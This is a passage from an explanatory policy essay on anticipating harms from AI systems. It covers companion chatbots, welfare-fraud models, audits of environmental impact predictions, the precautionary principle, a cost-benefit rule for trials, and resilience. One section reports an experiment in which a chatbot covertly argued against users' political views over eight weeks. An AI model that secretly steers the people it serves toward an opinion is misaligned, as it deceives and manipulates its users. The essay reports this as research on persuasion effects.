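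In the 1,331 cases that Jiao and colleagues studied, harm occurred more often alongside problems with deployment, governance or misuse than alongside defects in the model. They treat this result as provisional because two coders agreed only moderately on which failure to blame (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025, more than a year after the boy's death. In October 2026, Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the company had announced its bankruptcy. The company said in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction and that the service would keep running, though the sale still needed court approval and would not include under-18s' accounts. A new owner will have to decide which safeguards to keep, and will need to know why the company adopted them.

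### A feared effect that proved small

Warnings can also overstate a harm. Many people fear that a company could change its users' political views by quietly giving its chatbot an opinion to promote. Experiments had made this look plausible. For example, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. But participants in these experiments had agreed to talk with someone who would try to persuade them.

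Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the fear in more ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

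| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words naming basic income or arguing about it | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The change in general attitude was small but statistically significant.

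The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers therefore added economic news and suggested topics to every group's app, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw a mention.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times the actual result. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views did not change more. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably much less convincing than a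 sustained argument.

Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, because Velez and colleagues tested one little-discussed policy for eight weeks, using restrained instructions and models with no special training in persuasion. They also note that an effect this small could matter in a close election. The result is no reason to worry less about companion chatbots, because a lonely teenager who chooses to talk to one for hours gets far more exposure than these voters did.

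The earlier experiments correctly showed what AI can do in a persuasive conversation, but they couldn't show how often such conversations happen. A team can make the same mistake whenever it tests the last step of a scenario and assumes that the first step will happen. If the council fears that its companion chatbot will turn clients against their relatives, it should find out how often clients mention relatives, as well as what the chatbot says about them.

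### The record in environmental assessment

The best long record of checking such predictions comes from environmental impact assessment, which governments began to require around 1970 for projects such as mines and roads. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) compared 865 predictions for 28 British projects with what happened. The auditors could check only 488 (56 percent), because the rest were too vague, lacked data, or depended on timing. Of the checkable predictions, 383 (79 percent) were accurate or nearly so. The projects had only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

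The 79 percent is encouraging, but it leaves out the predictions that nobody could check. The true figure could be anywhere from 44 percent of the 865, if all of those were wrong, to 88 percent, if all were right. Vague predictions may well be less accurate than clear ones, since people tend to be vague when they don't know the answer.

Other audits are less reassuring. Maest and Kuipers (2007), in *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement*, compared predicted and actual water quality at 25 American mines. Mining had caused pollution above the legal limits at 76 percent of them. The campaign group Earthworks, summarizing the research, says that every mine was predicted to meet the standards, and that measures meant to prevent pollution failed at 64 percent. The 25 mines were case studies chosen from a larger group, so the rate for all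 mines may differ.

Before developers build a wind farm, assessors count the birds that use the site. *Weak Relationship Between Risk Assessment Studies and Recorded Mortality in Wind Farms* compared 53 such assessments with the number of birds that died at 20 completed wind farms and found little connection. The assessors had identified the right harm, but their counts poorly predicted how many birds would hit the turbines.

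Predicted benefits need checking too. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited the economic benefits that companies had forecast for coal mines in British Columbia. They point out that officials often approve a mine because they expect its benefits to outweigh the damage, but rarely check whether those benefits arrived. A welfare office that accepts some wrongful suspensions in return for lower costs makes the same kind of trade-off.

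*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, reports a similar pattern in the few follow-up studies available. Assessors seldom miss an impact completely, but they often get its size wrong. Their reports also tend to hide uncertainty, partly because the writers want to appear confident.

AI assessments will probably be less accurate than environmental ones. Environmental assessors can draw on decades of similar projects and measure many effects with instruments. People, unlike rivers, may also change their behaviour in response to a published forecast. The failed safeguards at the mines are still a useful warning, because an AI assessment often relies on a statement such as "a caseworker will review every flag", which is a prediction about what busy people will do. The office could make it testable by predicting that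 caseworkers will open the claimant's documents in at least 95 percent of cases, then checking the log after three months.

Canada already requires this kind of follow-up for major physical projects. The Government of Canada's *Guidance for Proponents* describes programs that check whether an assessment's predictions were accurate and whether its protective measures worked, so that the project can change if they didn't. Both checks would suit an AI system just as well.

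### Testing whether anticipation reduces harm

Checking whether predictions were accurate can't show whether anticipation protects people, because an accurate prediction may not prevent any harm, and a warning that people heed can look mistaken when the harm doesn't occur. A direct test would have to compare projects that used an anticipation method with similar projects that didn't.

A government could test whether full assessments reduce harm by choosing at random which of its offices must complete one before introducing an AI system. The other offices would follow their usual procedures, but should get the same number of extra staff hours for ordinary testing or discussion. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the assessing offices having more time. Random choice matters because careful offices are more likely to volunteer for an assessment and would probably cause less harm anyway.

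Investigators from outside the projects would then have to look for harm in the same way everywhere. If each office reported its own harms, those that had done an assessment might report more because they knew what to look for. The investigators could interview a random sample of claimants, check missed rent payments, and speak to relatives and landlords, who never use the system. They would need to continue for several years to catch slow effects. They would also need to count lost benefits, since an office can avoid every harm from a system by never launching it.

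The test would also have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of new systems cause serious harm within two years, and a good assessment halves that rate. The test would need about 200 systems in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only 2 percent of systems cause serious harm, it would need about 2,300 in each. Few countries could run a test this large alone, but several could use the same definitions and pool their results.

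A smaller trial could still measure what happens between a warning and a decision. Before launch, each office would log its predictions, the changes it made and the objections it rejected. When a harm occurred, investigators could tell whether the office had missed it, dismissed it or failed to measure it. If managers had dismissed most of these harms, the government would do better to strengthen the reviewer's powers than to buy a better brainstorming tool.

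## How much caution uncertain harms justify

The council's team may suspect that its companion chatbot will lead some clients to drop their friends. The suspicion is plausible but unproven. Launching the chatbot could do damage the council can't reverse, while waiting would leave people on the befriending list alone for longer. Environmental regulators have argued about choices like this for decades, mostly in terms of the precautionary principle.

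### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because the science was incomplete. The strong form also reverses the burden of proof. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed that society should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever proposes the activity has to make the case that it is safe.

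Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the labels "weak" and "strong" are themselves ambiguous. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions, which could apply to the companion chatbot like this:

| Version | What it might mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation | A regulator may restrict the app before anyone has proved that it isolates people |
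| Margin of safety | If studies find no harm below two hours of use a day, the app stops after one |
| Best available technology | The start-up must use the best safeguards that exist, unless it shows that the app poses no appreciable risk |
| Prohibition | Nobody may offer the app until the start-up shows that it poses no appreciable risk |

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he suggests that the response can grow with the evidence, from further research to public warnings to regulation. But he argues that the strong form "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every choice carries some risk. Slow drug approval protects patients from dangerous medicines but keeps other patients from medicines that would help them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. In Amsterdam, cancelling the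 welfare model sent applicants back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks, often those of the new technology, and overlook the rest.

Defenders reply that he attacked an extreme version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, limits the strong form to serious threats and notes that American law already uses it. The United States bans every new drug until its maker shows it is safe and effective, yet it still has a highly innovative drug industry.

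That is good evidence that reversing the burden of proof doesn't paralyse an industry. It doesn't show how many patients died waiting for approval, which was Sunstein's concern. Sachs and Sunstein disagree less than they seem to, because Sachs would let a company meet its burden by proving that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. They still disagree about who should do the research and which side should win when the evidence is inconclusive. The American regulator restricted only five substances in 35 years under the chemicals law that Sachs criticised, which required it to prove that a substance posed an unreasonable risk.

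### When a trial is worth its delay

A team often has a third option besides launching a system or abandoning it, which is to wait and run a trial. As a simple rule, the trial is worth its delay when:

probability of harm × chance that the trial detects it × harm then avoided > cost of waiting

Suppose the benefits office could do a six-month shadow run of its model, in which nobody acts on the flags. The office estimates a 20 percent chance that the model has a fault that would cause £25,000 of harm a month. After an ordinary launch, the office would take 20 months to notice the fault and switch the model off, so the total harm would be £500,000. The shadow run has a 70 percent chance of revealing the fault in time, so its expected benefit is £70,000 (0.2 × 0.7 × £500,000).

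The shadow run costs £20,000 in staff time, and the office gives up savings of £5,000 a month while it waits, for a total of £50,000. The run is worth this cost. If the probability of a fault were 10 percent, the expected benefit would be only £35,000, and the office should launch without the run. The two options break even at a probability of about 14 percent. If the model would also spare claimants some of the caseworkers' mistakes, the office should count those mistakes as a further harm of waiting.

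The answer changes if the office can undo a mistake quickly. If monitoring would reveal the fault within two months of launch, the shadow run would prevent only £50,000 of harm and be worth £7,000, so the office should launch and monitor closely. But if evictions during those two months did a further £600,000 of lasting damage, the shadow run would be worth £91,000.

A trial is more valuable when its result can protect people at many offices. At a 10 percent probability, the shadow run isn't worthwhile for a single office. But if ten similar offices planned to use the same model, and any fault would appear in all of them, one shadow run would be worth £350,000. If all ten waited for the result, they would lose £300,000 in savings and spend £20,000 on the trial, leaving a net benefit of £30,000. If nine of them weren't ready to launch for six months anyway, the total cost would be only £50,000.

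The rule leaves out false alarms. The shadow run might have a 10 percent chance of making a sound model look faulty, and the office would then lose five years of savings, or £300,000. That lowers the trial's expected value by £24,000 (0.8 × 0.1 × £300,000), to £46,000, which is less than the original cost of waiting. The office could reduce this loss by checking a bad result before abandoning the model.

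The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a sure small loss when the two cost the same on average. Sunstein gives the example of choosing between a sure loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people would rather lose the $20. A council that couldn't absorb a large claim for damages might reasonably pay for a trial that narrowly fails the rule.

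### When nobody can give a probability

For many social harms, the probability in the rule is a guess. If the office can say only that the probability of a fault is between 1 and 50 percent, the shadow run is worth anything from £3,500 to £175,000. The office may still be able to decide, because it only needs to know whether the probability is above 14 percent. If similar models have gone wrong in four offices out of ten, for example, the shadow run is probably worthwhile.

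Without such a record, choosing a middle estimate or treating every outcome as equally likely produces a calculation whose key number isn't based on evidence. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats real life like a casino where the odds are known.

One alternative, maximin, needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin selects an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore reserves it for cases where nobody can give reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes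 are realistic.

A child might talk to the soft toy that answers science questions every day from the age of three, and nobody knows how that would affect the child's relationships at fifteen. Families lose little by waiting, since children can learn science from books and people. Lasting damage to a child's development would be unacceptable. If research showed that such damage was a realistic possibility, Gardiner's conditions would favour holding the toy back. They give much less support to withholding the companion chatbot from a man who has no visitors, because company may matter to him a great deal.

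Neither rule helps with a harm nobody has thought of, because a team has nothing to put into the calculation. The team can still prefer decisions it can reverse, as Collingridge advised.

### Speculation and readiness

Thinking about remote harms takes time that a team could spend on present ones. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused both supporters and opponents of human enhancement of "speculative ethics". Such arguments begin with an "if", such as a technology that might one day be possible, then treat it as fact and continue with a "then", a consequence that seems to demand attention now. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, quotes his view that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures.

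Product teams can make the same mistake. Suppose someone says that playgrounds might empty if every child had an AI friend. An hour later, the team is planning conversation lessons for lonely ten-year-olds but still hasn't fixed the missing age check in the app that launches next month.

Nordmann's criticism is strongest against speculation about futures that are both distant and improbable. It has less force against concerns about companion chatbots, which already have many users. Even an unlikely harm can deserve attention if it would be severe enough. Armin Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of technology, thinks speculation has a place in reflecting on future technologies if people are clear about how little they know, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics. A team could use a speculative story to decide what to investigate without treating it as a reason to ban anything.

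The political scientist David Guston and others developed anticipatory governance largely around nanotechnology. Its supporters reply that they are trying to prepare institutions to respond as a technology develops, not to predict the future. To do this, they combine foresight, social research inside laboratories, and public discussion. Andrews draws a similar distinction between prediction, which looks for the single most likely future, and foresight, which prepares people for several plausible ones.

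The council, for instance, doesn't know whether the start-up will close, the rented model will change for the worse, or clients will tire of the app. It could keep 20 trained volunteers who can restart phone calls within a week, and they would be useful in all three cases. The council can justify this preparation without assuming that any one of them will happen. But it has to train the volunteers and cover their expenses, and no council can prepare for everything. Nordmann's objection still applies to a precaution that would help in only one remote future.

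### Resilience instead of anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more sceptical of trying to prevent harm in advance. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he contrasted anticipation with resilience, the ability to cope with trouble once it appears and to learn from it. Money spent guarding against many imagined dangers may be no use against the one that occurs, but general resources such as savings, knowledge and skilled staff can help with dangers nobody predicted. Wildavsky also thought that people make things safer largely by trial and error, so rules against risky trials can block safer products too.

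At the benefits office, a resilient measure would be a telephone line whose staff can restore a claimant's payments the same day. It would help whether the payments stopped because of the model, a misdirected letter or a tired caseworker, and the office wouldn't need to foresee the cause.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a current version of this argument. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, not just well-behaved models. They call resilience the most neglected defence and argue that it "must become central".

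They are less hostile to caution than Wildavsky was. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to delay meant to preserve the status quo. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, and ask how to make testing faster.

That suggestion also improves the rule for trials. If the benefits office could get the same information in three months, the cost of waiting would fall from £50,000 to £35,000 and the break-even probability from 14 to 10 percent, so trials would be justified in more cases. But the faster test has to be equally informative. Simulating people is the obvious shortcut for testing social harms, but simulations have so far been a poor guide to how real people respond.

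Resilience also needs some anticipation, because someone has to build the telephone line before the payments stop. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. To recover from a failure, an operator has to know which functions depend on AI and keep another way of running them.

The best objection to relying on resilience is that the lessons learned from a harm come too late for the people harmed first. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses software from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. That discovery may help later patients, but not a patient whose treatment was delayed because staff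 trusted the software.

Adding up costs and benefits hides this problem. Suppose the benefits model saves £60,000 a year, or £2 for each of 30,000 households, and costs 40 wrongly suspended claimants £500 each. The total benefit is three times the total harm, but 40 poor people bear all the harm so that other households can gain £2 each. De Backer (2026) complains in *Resilience without limits* that talk of resilience lets a society discuss loss without saying what it will lose. The office could respond by stating who is likely to lose money and using £20,000 of the savings to repay them promptly.

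Wildavsky could reply that caution also harms people, such as patients who die before a useful drug arrives. They are harder to identify but matter just as much, which is a good reason to count the harm from waiting in full. It doesn't justify leaving the people harmed by going ahead uncompensated, and some losses can't be compensated. Learning from mistakes is a reasonable policy when the mistakes are small, visible and repairable. Anticipating harms deserves more money and time when the harms could be grave or permanent, especially if the people at risk had no choice about taking part.

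### Harms that someone should have foreseen

Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) distinguish unforeseen harms from unforeseeable ones in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American research group. They argue that people are responsible for effects they should have foreseen, even if they didn't. On this view, a developer that launches a system before learning about its effects can't excuse the damage just by saying that nobody foresaw it.

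Self-driving cars might use less fuel per mile but still increase total fuel use, because easier travel could lead people to drive more. If fuel use per mile fell by 20 percent and total mileage rose by 30 percent, total fuel use would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A company that calculated only the saving per mile would miss this increase, even though it could have foreseen it.

Bliss and colleagues call many harms "willfully unforeseen", though the pressures behind them don't require anyone to wish for harm. Companies reward staff for writing code and for benefits close to their own work, while universities reward publications and grants. Developers are also often far removed from the people who could easily tell them what might go wrong.

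The paper doesn't specify how much investigation is enough, and without a standard, almost any harm can look foreseeable afterwards. The rule for trials suggests that failing to check is blameworthy if, given what people knew at the time, the harm a check could be expected to prevent outweighed the burden of checking. American courts have a similar test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. At Kenwood High School, someone could have opened a cancelled alert on a phone and zoomed in on the picture in a few minutes. Nobody could have checked as easily how a chatbot will affect today's children at thirty.

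Problems found early also cost less to fix. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report which found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. That figure comes from ordinary software, so it is only a rough guide to social harms, some of which nobody can correct.

Holding people responsible for what they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose a start-up believes there is a 10 percent chance that its app will do £3 million of harm. Investigating would settle the question for £50,000, and fixing any fault would cost another £1 million. Looking would cost the start-up £150,000 on average and prevent £300,000 of harm. But if injured users have only a 20 percent chance of winning compensation, not looking would cost it £60,000 on average (0.1 × 0.2 × £3 million). Not looking saves the start-up money whenever the users' chance of winning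 is below 50 percent.

Sachs describes this pattern in the American chemical industry, using the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term "strategic ignorance". Manufacturers had good reasons not to test their products, because the regulator had to prove that a chemical was dangerous and research could help injured people sue. By 2011, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce. The European Union changed the incentive with its "No Data, No Market" rule, which requires companies to submit such data before selling a chemical in large quantities.

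A similar rule for AI would work best for harms with an agreed test, such as the share of eligible claimants that a model wrongly flags. It would do less for the lunch club, because no standard test covers that kind of harm and a company has no reason to invent one that its own product might fail. Regulators could charge developers a fee and use it to pay independent researchers, who would lose nothing by finding such harms, to look for them.
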